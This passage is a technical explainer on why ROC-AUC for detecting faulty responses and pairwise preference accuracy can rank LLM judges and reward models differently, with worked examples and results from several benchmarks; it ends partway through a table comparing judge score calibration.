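ROC-AUC made real differences between the datasets easier to see. A simple measure of word overlap between a text and its source scored 0.864 on BEGIN, a dialogue dataset, but 0.462 on MNBM, a set of summaries. Different shares of inconsistent texts cannot alone explain this gap. Honovich and colleagues found that the score on BEGIN was high because its consistent texts share many more words with their sources than its inconsistent ones do. Across nine datasets, word overlap averaged 0.638, the best single method 0.815, and a combination of the three best methods 0.860.

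Where a dataset had separate development and test portions, they also reported accuracy. This required a threshold, which they chose on the development portion by maximising:

√(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Even a fixed rule like this can result in a tie between thresholds. In the ten-response example, thresholds of 5 and 7 both give 0.69, although one catches three of the five errors and the other catches four.

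Other work on factual consistency soon adopted the benchmark's use of ROC-AUC. *WeCheck* (2022) reported it for the same reason, that the methods need no set threshold. In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) preferred it to balanced accuracy for that reason too, and used a separate measure for ranking pairs of summaries. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) criticized the practice, using TRUE's data to argue that a high ROC-AUC may not lead to accurate decisions.

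Liu and colleagues therefore had precedents when they called ROC-AUC a standard metric in 2025. The metric also suits their test, because most responses in ReaLMistake are faulty and the judges scored them on different scales.

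## Why error detection and pairwise preference are scored separately

ROC-AUC and pairwise accuracy both measure the share of pairs a judge orders correctly, but they count different pairs. Pairwise accuracy uses two responses to the same prompt. ROC-AUC uses every combination of one clean and one faulty response, and most of these combinations pair responses to different prompts. A judge can order within-prompt pairs well and cross-prompt pairs badly, or the reverse. The labels also differ, because a preference compares two responses while an error label describes one. Liu and colleagues gave no reasons for scoring the two separately, so both reasons here are inferred from how the measures work.

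### Which pairs enter each score

GPT-4's fact verifications in ReaLMistake form 88 × 52 = 4,576 pairs of one faulty and one clean response. A pair would be within-prompt only if GPT-4 had answered the same prompt twice. If a dataset has only one response per prompt, every pair is cross-prompt, so pairwise accuracy cannot be computed.

Some datasets have several responses per prompt. For these, Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the area into two parts:

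ROC-AUC = λ × A_within + (1 − λ) × A_cross

Here λ is the share of clean–faulty pairs that come from the same prompt. A_within is the share of those pairs that the judge orders correctly, A_cross is the same share for pairs from different prompts, and ties count as half in both. If prompt i has f_i faulty and c_i clean responses, then:

λ = Σ f_i c_i / (Σ f_i × Σ c_i)

Collecting more responses per prompt barely raises λ. When every prompt has the same number of responses, λ is at most 1 divided by the number of prompts, so a dataset with 500 prompts has at most 0.2% within-prompt pairs. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found that more than 99.93% of pairs combined different tasks or different models, in collections where AI agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. On a dataset of ordinary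 size, ROC-AUC therefore almost entirely measures cross-prompt ordering.

### Two judges with opposite results

Suppose a judge scores one clean and one faulty response to each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Clean response | Faulty response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

The clean response outscores the faulty one on every prompt, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. ROC-AUC compares every clean response with every faulty response, which gives nine pairs. The clean response to A outscores all three faulty responses, the clean response to B outscores two, and the clean response to C outscores one, so the ROC-AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. No single threshold works well. For example, flagging scores of 5 or below catches two of the three faulty responses but also flags the clean response to C.

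With n prompts in the same pattern, the judge orders n + (n − 1) + … + 1 of the n² pairs correctly:

ROC-AUC = (n + 1) / (2n)

This ROC-AUC is 0.55 for ten prompts and 0.505 for a hundred. It is the lowest possible for a judge that ranks perfectly within prompts when each prompt has one clean and one faulty response. For any two prompts A and B, if the faulty response to A outscores the clean response to B, then the clean response to A must outscore the faulty response to B. The judge therefore gets at least half of the cross-prompt pairs right.

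The opposite can happen when prompts differ in difficulty. Here a judge scores ten responses to an easy prompt and ten to a hard one:

| Prompt | Clean responses | Faulty responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Nine, all scored 8 | One, scored 9 |
| Hard | One, scored 1 | Nine, all scored 2 |

The judge scores faulty responses above clean ones on both prompts, so its pairwise accuracy is zero. But 81 of the 100 clean–faulty pairs combine a clean response to the easy prompt with a faulty response to the hard one. The judge orders all 81 correctly and the other 19 incorrectly, so its ROC-AUC is 0.81. Its scores reflect which prompt is hard, but they don't help identify which responses to a given prompt are faulty.

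Flagging every response that scores 5 or below would catch 90% of the faulty responses and wrongly flag 10% of the clean ones, which looks like good error detection. Best-of-10 sampling with the same scores would still return a faulty response to both prompts, even though picking at random would give a clean response to the easy prompt nine times out of ten.

Reversing all 20 scores gives a judge with a pairwise accuracy of 100% but a ROC-AUC of 0.19. When the share of faulty responses varies between prompts, a judge can rank responses perfectly within each prompt and still have a ROC-AUC below 0.5.

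### Preference training does not fix the level of the scores

Scores like those for prompts A, B and C can easily arise from training on preferences. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x. An offset f(x), which can be any function of the prompt, cancels out of that difference:

[r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

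The probability and the training loss therefore stay the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the same result for rankings of more than two responses, and *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) gives a short proof for the loss.

In the three-prompt example, if we subtract 6 from both scores for A and 3 from both scores for B, every clean response scores 3 and every faulty one scores 2. The Bradley–Terry probability for each pair stays at 0.73, but ROC-AUC rises from 0.67 to 1. Training on within-prompt preferences therefore does not favor the adjusted scores, even though they detect errors perfectly.

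These offsets are harmless when reward models are used to train language models, which is their usual purpose. *Direct Preference Optimization* also shows that two reward functions that differ only by f(x) lead to the same optimal language model in the usual form of RLHF. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy gradient, the main family of methods for this training. Policy gradient uses a response's advantage, which is its reward minus the language model's current average reward on that prompt. An offset shifts both by the same amount, so it cancels out.

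Developers therefore have a good reason to judge these models by within-prompt ranking. Shang and colleagues add that ranking accuracy is practical to measure because it needs only preference labels, which people can supply, and not the true reward of each response.

Flagging single responses requires reward scores on a common scale, because one threshold has to work for many prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer, which converts reward scores into probabilities, for uses that need reliable confidence. This can make a threshold easier to interpret, but if the layer only rescales the scores, their order doesn't change, so the ROC-AUC stays the same.

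Removing the offsets requires information about the prompt. An operator could sample several responses to each prompt and subtract their average score, which would make the scores for A, B and C identical. But this also removes real differences in response quality between prompts. If every response to a prompt is faulty, the best of them will score above the average and appear error-free.

### Whether a shared network provides a common scale

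The derivation shows which offsets the loss permits, but not which ones a trained model has. A reward model uses the same network for every prompt, so if it learns to give self-contradictory responses lower scores, it will probably do so on new prompts too. Regularisation, which discourages large weights, may also keep the offsets small. Scores could therefore end up on a usable common scale even though the loss doesn't require one.

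The best scalar reward model in the *LIBRA* tests did better than guessing with one threshold for all problems, which is some evidence that its scores are at least partly comparable across problems. That result alone does not show whether its remaining mistakes came from score offsets between problems or from errors it failed to detect.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue theoretically for a common reward scale across prompts. They treat the reward as a single smooth function of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response together. Under further assumptions about the network and the data, the learned reward approaches the true reward, up to an additive constant, as the number of comparisons grows. If that constant is the same for all prompts, it does not affect ROC-AUC.

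Their framework allows the two responses in a comparison to answer different prompts. If both responses always answer the same prompt, the true reward plus a smooth prompt-dependent offset f(x) fits the data as well as the true reward alone, no matter how many comparisons are collected. Comparisons across prompts can rule out such an offset, because changing one prompt's offset then changes the predicted result.

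Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons with six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model, rather than human annotators, labeled 40,000 pairs. In one condition, both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, and in the other, the researchers drew two prompt–response combinations at random. Reward models trained on the cross-prompt pairs were better at choosing among 500 responses to a new prompt.

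The researchers attribute the benefit of cross-prompt pairs to cleaner labels. Responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so annotators can easily choose the wrong one, while responses to different prompts tend to differ more. In a worked example, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and 84.3% when the spread in quality is about three times as large. The experiments fit this explanation, since the benefit was greatest when the two responses to a prompt were similar and mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

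The results are weaker evidence about error detection. The experiment tested choosing among responses to one prompt, not whether scores were comparable across prompts. The annotator was also a reward model, and any offsets in its scores would have affected its cross-prompt labels. People might struggle to say whether a poem is better than an answer about tax, although they could say which one contains a mistake.

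Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers that treat each response separately and predict whether it won its comparison. Adding an offset to the scores does change the loss here, so each score has a fixed meaning, which is the response's chance of winning. A faulty response can still win its comparison, so the classifier puts responses on a common scale for winning comparisons, not for correctness.

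### How much a judge can gain from the prompt alone

Real predictors can reach a high ROC-AUC the same way the judge did, by recognising hard prompts. Bulut tested a method that scores a solution without reading it, using the share of other attempts at the same problem that were correct. Its ROC-AUC was 0.873 on 192,315 mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

Bulut then examined a probe that uses a model's internal activations after the first four tokens of a solution to predict whether the solution will be correct. The probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.849 across problems, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, which is no better than chance.

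Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found the same pattern in the confidence of models that answered mathematics and science questions. They measured confidence as the gap between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over each response. The table gives the share of pairs in which the correct response had the higher confidence, averaged over three benchmarks.

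| Answering model | Same question | Different questions | All pairs (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B-A4B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |

About 99% of the pairs combined answers to different questions, so the last two columns are nearly identical. Gemma 4-26B-A4B has a respectable ROC-AUC of 0.763, but its confidence does not help choose between two answers to the same question.

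Much of the difference came from questions that a model always or never answered correctly. In a related analysis, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model's average confidence was higher on questions it answered correctly more often. This cross-question measure was 0.740 on all questions but 0.666 on those with both correct and incorrect answers. The within-question figure in that analysis was 0.615, close enough to 0.666 that the gap could be due to chance.

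These studies concern a model's confidence in its own answers and early predictions of success. The gap may be smaller for a judge that reads a finished response, because it has more direct evidence of a mistake. Bulut recommends either within-problem evaluation or a baseline that sees only the question. A benchmark for judges could adapt this baseline by asking the judge to score each prompt without its response. If the ROC-AUC stays close to what the judge gets with responses, most of its normal score could come from recognising hard prompts.

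Error-detection scores may reasonably credit a reward model for recognising hard prompts, because responses to those prompts are more often faulty. An operator who can check only some responses would do well to start with them. But knowing that a prompt is hard doesn't help to choose between two responses to it.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this difference by replaying recorded agent runs with a fixed budget. Choosing which tasks to attempt based on past success rates solved more tasks than stopping runs that looked likely to fail. Early stopping became worthwhile only when the monitor's within-task ROC-AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Some predictors would have looked much better on pooled results, including one that after five turns scored 0.686 across all runs but 0.543 among runs by the same model on the same task.

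Zhou and colleagues found that confidence near the start of a response mainly reflected the question's difficulty, so they used it to decide how many responses to generate. Confidence near the end better indicated whether that response was correct, so they used it to weight the votes for the final answer. Compared with a plain majority vote among 256 responses, the combined system raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% and generated 82.4% fewer tokens.

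Combining datasets creates the same problem on a larger scale. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports a combined ROC-AUC for four parts of a benchmark, but not as a main result. A method can raise that figure by giving higher confidence to the easier parts, even if it cannot separate correct from incorrect answers within any of them.

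ReaLMistake's fact verifications show how large this effect can be. GPT-4's responses include 88 faulty and 52 clean ones, and Llama 2's include 129 faulty and 31 clean ones. A judge that gave every GPT-4 response a 1 and every Llama 2 response a 0 would have a ROC-AUC of 0.61 on the combined set, just from recognising which model wrote the response. Its ROC-AUC would be 0.50 on each model's responses separately.

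### What preferences and error labels record

A judge could score differently on the two measures even if both used the same pairs, because the labels record different things. A preference combines correctness with style, helpfulness and detail, and it depends on which responses are being compared. An error label depends only on the response itself and a stated definition of an error.

A hypothetical example shows how much error detection and pairwise preference can differ. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of responses. In 40 pairs, only one response contains errors, and the annotators prefer the error-free one in 34 of them. In the other 60, both responses contain errors or neither does, and the annotators choose on other grounds.

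A perfect error detector that gives every clean response a 1 and every faulty response a 0 has a ROC-AUC of 1. In 40 of the 100 preference pairs, only one response has an error, and the detector agrees with the preference in 34 of them. It ties on the other 60 pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is only 64% with half credit for ties. A judge that matches every preference has a pairwise accuracy of 100%, but it ranks the faulty response above the clean one in 6 of those 40 pairs.

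Malik and colleagues faced this conflict when they built the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, such as a ban on using a certain letter. They saw no clear answer to whether a poor response that follows the instruction is better than a good one that breaks it. To keep general quality roughly equal, they took each prompt's responses from a single model. They also dropped some of the strictest constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because following them made responses much worse. An error label avoids having to decide which response is better, because breaking the instruction is an error however good the rest of the response is.

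*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, keeps human preference labels and correctness labels in separate parts of its benchmark, PPE. The first part has 16,038 pairs of responses with human preferences. The second has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and every response has a correctness label that a program can verify.

Models that score well on one kind of label can still score well on the other. Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on both parts of PPE and found a correlation of 0.93 between the scores. However, they had trained some of these models on reversed preferences, and those models do badly on both parts, which raises the correlation. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the two parts would rank competent models similarly.

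### Why averaging the two numbers is hard to interpret

A point of pairwise accuracy is not equivalent to a point of ROC-AUC, even though random scoring gives 50% on both when each preference test offers two responses, so averaging them can mislead. Suppose one judge has a pairwise accuracy of 80% and a ROC-AUC of 0.60, while another has 60% and 0.80. Both average 70%, but an operator who wants the best of several responses should generally choose the first, and one who wants to flag faulty responses should generally choose the second.

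The measures can also have different practical maximums. If annotators often disagree about which response is better, no judge can match all their choices, so 75% might be close to the best possible pairwise accuracy. An ROC-AUC of 0.75 might be mediocre on a benchmark with clear errors. A five-point gain could therefore be a much bigger improvement on one measure than on the other.

An equal average of the two scores also gives within-prompt pairs at least half the weight, although they are usually a tiny share of the pairs ROC-AUC compares. Those weights might make sense if, for example, a product uses the judge equally for selecting and flagging responses. Without such a reason, the average doesn't correspond to any particular use.

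Random guessing scores 50% on both pairwise accuracy and ROC-AUC, but it scores lower when a preference test has more than two options. Guessing gives 25% on most of RewardBench 2, so averaging that accuracy with ROC-AUC would give a chance level of 37.5%. Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy across their preference benchmarks but kept the ROC-AUC on ReaLMistake separate.

### RewardBench 2's Ties score as a partial bridge

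The Ties part of RewardBench 2 is closer to error detection than ordinary preference pairs are. It has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly favouring red over green. Malik and colleagues wrote the examples with help from AI models and verified the answers by hand.

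The score is a weighted combination of two tests:

- **Accuracy:** every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect answer.
- **Margin:** the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Suppose a judge gives red 8, green 7, violet 6 and the incorrect answer pink 5. It passes the accuracy test because all three correct answers score higher than pink. But the correct scores span 2 points and the lowest is only 1 point above pink, so the judge fails the margin test. Scores of 8, 7.8, 7.6 and 5 would pass both.

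The labels are absolute, as in error detection, and several answers can be correct. The margin test also penalises a model for arbitrary preferences among correct answers, which pairwise accuracy on correct–incorrect pairs does not measure. Unlike ROC-AUC, the test depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. For example, scores of 3 and 2 for correct answers and 0.5 for an incorrect one pass, but their squares fail, although the order is the same.

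A model's Ties score can differ considerably from its overall score. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score, 84.1, and scored 81.2 on Ties, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b scored 80.5 overall and 90.6 on Ties. Training data made a large difference for reward models that Malik and colleagues built on Qwen 7B Instruct. The best model scored 62.4 on Ties with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both combined.

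The researchers had general-purpose language models judge answers either by picking the best one from a list or by rating each one separately from 1 to 10. With separate ratings, the judges often gave several answers the same number. Such ties are harmless when the answers are equally correct but a failure when one of them is wrong.

Ties still compares scores only within a prompt. Adding 100 to every score for the rainbow question changes neither part of the result, so a judge could get a perfect score on Ties while rating the wrong answer "pink" far above the correct answer to another question.

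## What happens when the same judges take both tests

Few studies have given the same judges both a ranking test and a test of single responses. In those that have, a judge's standing has sometimes changed a great deal between the two. But the tests usually also differ in their tasks, prompts or scoring rules, and these differences affect the comparison too.

### A ranking that changes between benchmarks

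Liu and colleagues ran several judges on ReaLMistake and on preference benchmarks. The table shows the five judges with results on every test, ordered by ROC-AUC on ReaLMistake. The other columns give accuracy at picking the best response. PPE Correctness uses answers that a program can check, PPE Preference uses votes from Chatbot Arena, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. All figures are percentages.

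| Judge | ReaLMistake (ROC-AUC) | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | RewardBench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, eight votes | 74.4 | 60.3 | 64.9 | 87.7 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 57.6 | 67.1 | 86.7 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 72.2 | 59.8 | 64.7 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 62.8 | 81.5 | 65.7 |
| Bradley–Terry model (27B) | 69.3 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 81.7 | 57.9 |

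The Bradley–Terry model ranks first of the five judges on PPE Correctness and last on ReaLMistake, while GPT-4o goes from last to within 0.1 points of first. Pairwise accuracy and ROC-AUC don't seem to conflict in general, though, because on RewardBench, which also uses pairwise accuracy, the judges finish in nearly the same order as on ReaLMistake. Only DeepSeek-V2.5 and the Bradley–Terry model swap places, and they are at most 0.2 points apart on either of those two tests.

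Much of the Bradley–Terry model's lead on PPE Correctness comes from short programs. It beats DeepSeek-GRM-27B by an average of 6.9 points over five tasks, but the lead is 18.7 points on short programs and averages about 4 points on the other four tasks. DeepSeek-GRM-27B scores 50.1% on short programs, which is no better than guessing. ReaLMistake has no programming task, so the Bradley–Terry model's strength in programming doesn't help it there. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of reasoning problems and their answers, while generative judges need stronger reasoning to examine a response thoroughly.

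The two judges also had different training data. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM-27B partly on single responses labeled correct or incorrect, but left these examples out when they trained the Bradley–Terry model. DeepSeek-GRM-27B's 2.9-point lead on ReaLMistake could come from those examples, from its written critiques or, in part, from sampling error. A version of DeepSeek-GRM trained without the single-response examples would help separate these explanations, but the paper has no ReaLMistake result for one.

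A difference in judging prompts may also have contributed to GPT-4o's fall on PPE Correctness. Liu and colleagues list its preference scores as previously reported results, so the prompt may not have matched the one they used on ReaLMistake. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the full paper on PPE, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two established judging prompts. Its average accuracy on PPE Correctness was 68% with one and 59% with the other, a gap as large as the one between the Bradley–Terry model and GPT-4o.

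The Bradley–Terry model scored 69.3 on ReaLMistake, while Gemma-2-27B-it, an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family, scored 65.8. The Bradley–Terry training loss allows a different offset for every prompt, and large offsets would have pushed the model's ROC-AUC towards 50. The result therefore supports the view that a shared network gives scores a partly common scale even when every training pair compares responses to the same prompt. The evidence is limited because Liu and colleagues published only one overall figure per judge. If that figure pools the responses of GPT-4 and Llama 2, a judge could gain some of its score by recognising which model wrote a response.

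### How much of the voting gain comes from ties

Voting raised DeepSeek-GRM-27B's ROC-AUC on ReaLMistake by 2.2 points but its accuracy on PPE Correctness by only 0.5. Fewer ties may explain part of the larger gain. Suppose one run gives equal scores to both responses in 20% of clean–faulty pairs, and the total scores from eight runs order 60% of those pairs correctly and the rest incorrectly. ROC-AUC counts a tie as half correct, so it rises by 20% × (60% − 50%), or 2 points, even if no other pair changes.

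Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could have done so by rounding the average of the eight scores to a whole number from 1 to 10 and recalculating ROC-AUC. The part of the gain that disappeared would be due to the finer scale, and the rest would have to come from better judgements.

The judge also generated text differently in the single runs than in the eight runs used for voting. By default, it picked its most likely token at each step in single runs, but sampled with some randomness for voting. On the preference benchmarks, a single sampled run averaged 67.9%, against 69.9% for the default. If sampling also lowers single-run scores on ReaLMistake, voting improves on a single sampled run by more than 2.2 points.

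The paper's overall average covers only the four preference benchmarks, so it leaves out the gain on ReaLMistake. DeepSeek-GRM-27B leads the Bradley–Terry model on that average by 69.9% to 68.6%. Someone choosing a judge to flag errors in single responses would learn little from those scores and would need the ReaLMistake results, which are in an appendix.

### A ROC-AUC that mostly measures ranking

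PPE also has a ROC-AUC, but it measures something closer to pairwise accuracy. Its correctness part contains 32 responses per prompt, all from the same language model, each with a right-or-wrong label. Before calculating ROC-AUC, Frick and colleagues rescale a reward model's scores separately for each prompt, a step called min–max scaling:

scaled score = (score − lowest score for the prompt) / (highest score for the prompt − lowest score for the prompt)

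The worst response to each prompt then scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes any offset that the reward model adds to all the responses to one prompt. It also removes differences in spread between prompts, such as scores ranging over 2 points on one prompt and 20 on another.

Two judges from the previous section show the effect. On three prompts, one judge scored the clean and faulty responses 9 and 8, 6 and 5, and 3 and 2. Its ROC-AUC was 0.67, but scaling gives every clean response a 1 and every faulty one a 0, which raises the ROC-AUC to 1. The other judge gave lower scores on the harder of two prompts, but on both prompts it scored the faulty responses above the clean ones. Its ROC-AUC was 0.81, and scaling lowers it to 0. In both cases, the scaled ROC-AUC equals the judge's pairwise accuracy.

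The match isn't always exact. Suppose a judge gives two faulty responses to one prompt −20 and 8, and a clean response 9. The −20 stretches the range, so the second faulty response gets a scaled score of 0.97. On another prompt, the judge gives a faulty response 2 and two clean ones 5 and 8, so the clean response with a 5 gets a scaled score of 0.5. The judge ordered every within-prompt pair correctly, but ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89, because the faulty response with 0.97 outranks the clean one with 0.5.

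Frick and colleagues also dropped most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. Together with the scaling, this removes much of the advantage a judge could gain by recognising hard prompts.

The published results fit this account. For each of the ten reward models with both a pairwise accuracy and a ROC-AUC on PPE Correctness, the two scores, averaged over the five tasks, differ by at most about 0.02. Athene-RM-70B, for example, has a pairwise accuracy of 0.69 and a ROC-AUC of 0.68, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has 0.56 and 0.55. Some gaps on individual tasks are larger, such as on competition mathematics, where Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B has a pairwise accuracy of 0.68 and a ROC-AUC of 0.62.

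An operator with only one response can't apply this scaling, because it requires the highest and lowest scores among several responses to the same prompt. PPE's ROC-AUC is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model would detect errors in a single response.

### Predicting the results of training

Frick and colleagues developed these measures to predict how good a language model becomes after training with a given reward model. To test the predictions, they trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 responses. The researchers took the highest-scoring response as "chosen" and another as "rejected", then trained the language model on the pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models over six days in September 2024 and cast 12,190 votes.

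Among the measures based on correctness, ROC-AUC had the highest correlation with the vote-based ranking across the five tasks, including tasks where other measures had almost no correlation with it. Accuracy on human preference pairs had an even higher correlation. The researchers also report a correlation of 77% between their evaluations and the outcome of training.

Across the nine reward models, the correlation with the models' Arena scores is about 0.63 for ROC-AUC and 0.60 for pairwise accuracy on the same tasks, calculated from the published averages. Removing the models with the highest and lowest ROC-AUC reduces these correlations to 0.13 and 0.05. With so few models, the small advantage of ROC-AUC could easily be due to chance.

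The experiment also doesn't require a reward model's scores to be comparable across prompts, because the training pairs reflect only how the model ranks the 16 responses to each prompt. Frick and colleagues add that other training methods, such as those that generate new responses during training, may need different properties from a reward model.

The outcome was popularity with voters, which can differ from correctness even when the voters are experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared pairs of answers to medical questions and also rated answers for harmlessness on a scale from −2 to 2, where a negative rating meant a clinically meaningful problem. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest preference score of the 12 models listed, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were negative. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-lowest preference score, and 6.8% of its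 ratings were negative. These figures can't be used to rank the models' safety, because the models did not all answer the same questions, but they show why agreement with expert preferences is a poor substitute for error labels.

### Scoring proofs separately or side by side

FormalRewardBench, a set of correct and incorrect Lean proofs, has a pointwise and a pairwise test. In the pointwise test, the judge scores a correct and an incorrect proof separately and succeeds if the correct one gets the higher score. In the pairwise test, the judge sees both proofs together and must choose the correct one whichever comes first.

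Some judges did far better on one test than on the other. Gödel-Prover-SFT, a model trained to write proofs, scored 36.4% pointwise and 0.8% pairwise, while RISE-Judge-7B scored 18.9% and 32.0%. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that the tests measure different abilities, and that the pointwise test shows whether a judge can give meaningful absolute scores.

However, the pointwise test can't show that, because it still compares two proofs of the same theorem. As in PPE, the scores only need to be comparable within a prompt.

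Part of the gap comes from how the two tests count successes. The pointwise rule requires a strictly higher score, so a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success. A judge that gave every proof a 7 would score 0%. One that tied on 27% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score about 36%, close to Gödel-Prover-SFT's result. The pairwise rule penalises position bias, the tendency to favour a proof because of the order in which the two appear.

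The next table shows the effect of this rule. The average over the two orders is the accuracy a judge would have if each order counted separately.

| Judge | Pointwise | Correct proof first | Correct proof second | Average over orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 85.0% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 59.8% |
| Selene-1-70B | 46.8% | 50.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 44.4% |
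| RISE-Judge-7B | 18.9% | 33.2% | 58.4% | 45.8% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 13.7% | 94.9% | 9.8% | 52.4% | 9.4% |

All four judges do better when they see both proofs under the averaged rule, but three of the four appear to do better when they score the proofs separately under the stricter rule. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the first proof almost regardless of its content, so its pairwise score drops from about chance level under the averaged rule to 9.4% under the stricter one. A difference between pointwise and pairwise percentages on this benchmark is therefore little evidence of which format helps a judge perform better.

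### Flagging one clinical note without its twin

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because it uses the same judges, clinical notes and errors in both tests. AI scribes draft these notes from recorded consultations, and a judge can check a note against the transcript for mistakes. The researchers built 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. They removed a fact established in the transcript from 298 copies and added or altered something in the other 202.

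The judge scored every note separately. For the paired test, the researchers calculated how often the faulty note scored below its clean twin, counting ties as half. They also measured how well the same scores separated faulty notes from clean ones overall, since a clinic would have no clean twin for comparison. They tried eight judge designs on 495 of the pairs, and the table shows four. "Faithfulness" means checking that the transcript supports the note, and "completeness" means checking for missing information.

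| Judge design | Paired, added or altered facts | Paired, omissions | ROC-AUC, omissions | Recall, omissions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, one yes-or-no verdict | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, one yes-or-no verdict | 0.792 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, one score | 0.895 | 0.585 | 0.573 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
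| Faithfulness and completeness, eight scores combined | 0.939 | 0.634 | 0.575 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges were good at ranking notes with added or altered facts below their twins, but they were close to chance on omissions. Their ROC-AUC on omissions was also close to chance, from 0.503 to 0.575 across the eight designs, and for most designs it nearly equaled the paired figure. The judges therefore did poorly on single notes mainly because they failed to notice missing facts, not because their scores lacked a common scale.

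Combining eight scores raised the paired result on omissions from 0.585 to 0.634, but ROC-AUC only rose from 0.573 to 0.575. A likely reason is that a missing fact lowers a note's average score slightly, enough to place the note below an otherwise identical one but too little to stand out from the ordinary variation between notes. Combining scores did raise ROC-AUC on ReaLMistake, so its effect depends on the judge and the errors.

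When the judge could detect the errors, it did well even when judging texts one at a time. Fox and colleagues ran their best design on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians had labeled the errors. All the errors were substitutions. The paired result was 0.827 and the ROC-AUC was 0.811. The judge caught 51.3% of the faulty texts at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

A variation on that test shows why it helps to measure ROC-AUC as well as recall. Asking the judge to check for completeness as well as faithfulness raised recall from 87.8% to 96.8%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%. The ROC-AUC of the two versions differed by only 0.011, so the longer instruction made the judge flag more texts without making it much better at telling faulty ones from clean ones.

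A different procedure worked better for omissions. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. Doing this in a single prompt caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Using separate steps caught 24.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing these notes, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. On a smaller set held back from prompt optimisation, the multi-step version caught 20.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

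The main results come from one family of GPT models, run without extended reasoning to keep costs down. A Gemini model with a completeness prompt caught about 20% of omissions, with a false alarm rate of at most 3.6%. Its reasoning could not be switched off, so the improvement might come from the model or from the reasoning. The Gemini model was still much better at detecting added or altered facts than omissions.

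### Judges that agree on order but not on level

A judge with usable rankings can still be badly wrong about how many responses are acceptable. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with 4,501 ratings from workers experienced in various occupations. The workers had rated AI responses to tasks from their own field on a nine-point scale, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits.

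Two of the judges had almost the same pairwise accuracy but gave very different scores:

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Average difference from workers' scores | Share rated 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| A judge fine-tuned on worker ratings | 0.596 | +1.21 | about 90% |
| Workers | – | 0 | 61.1% |

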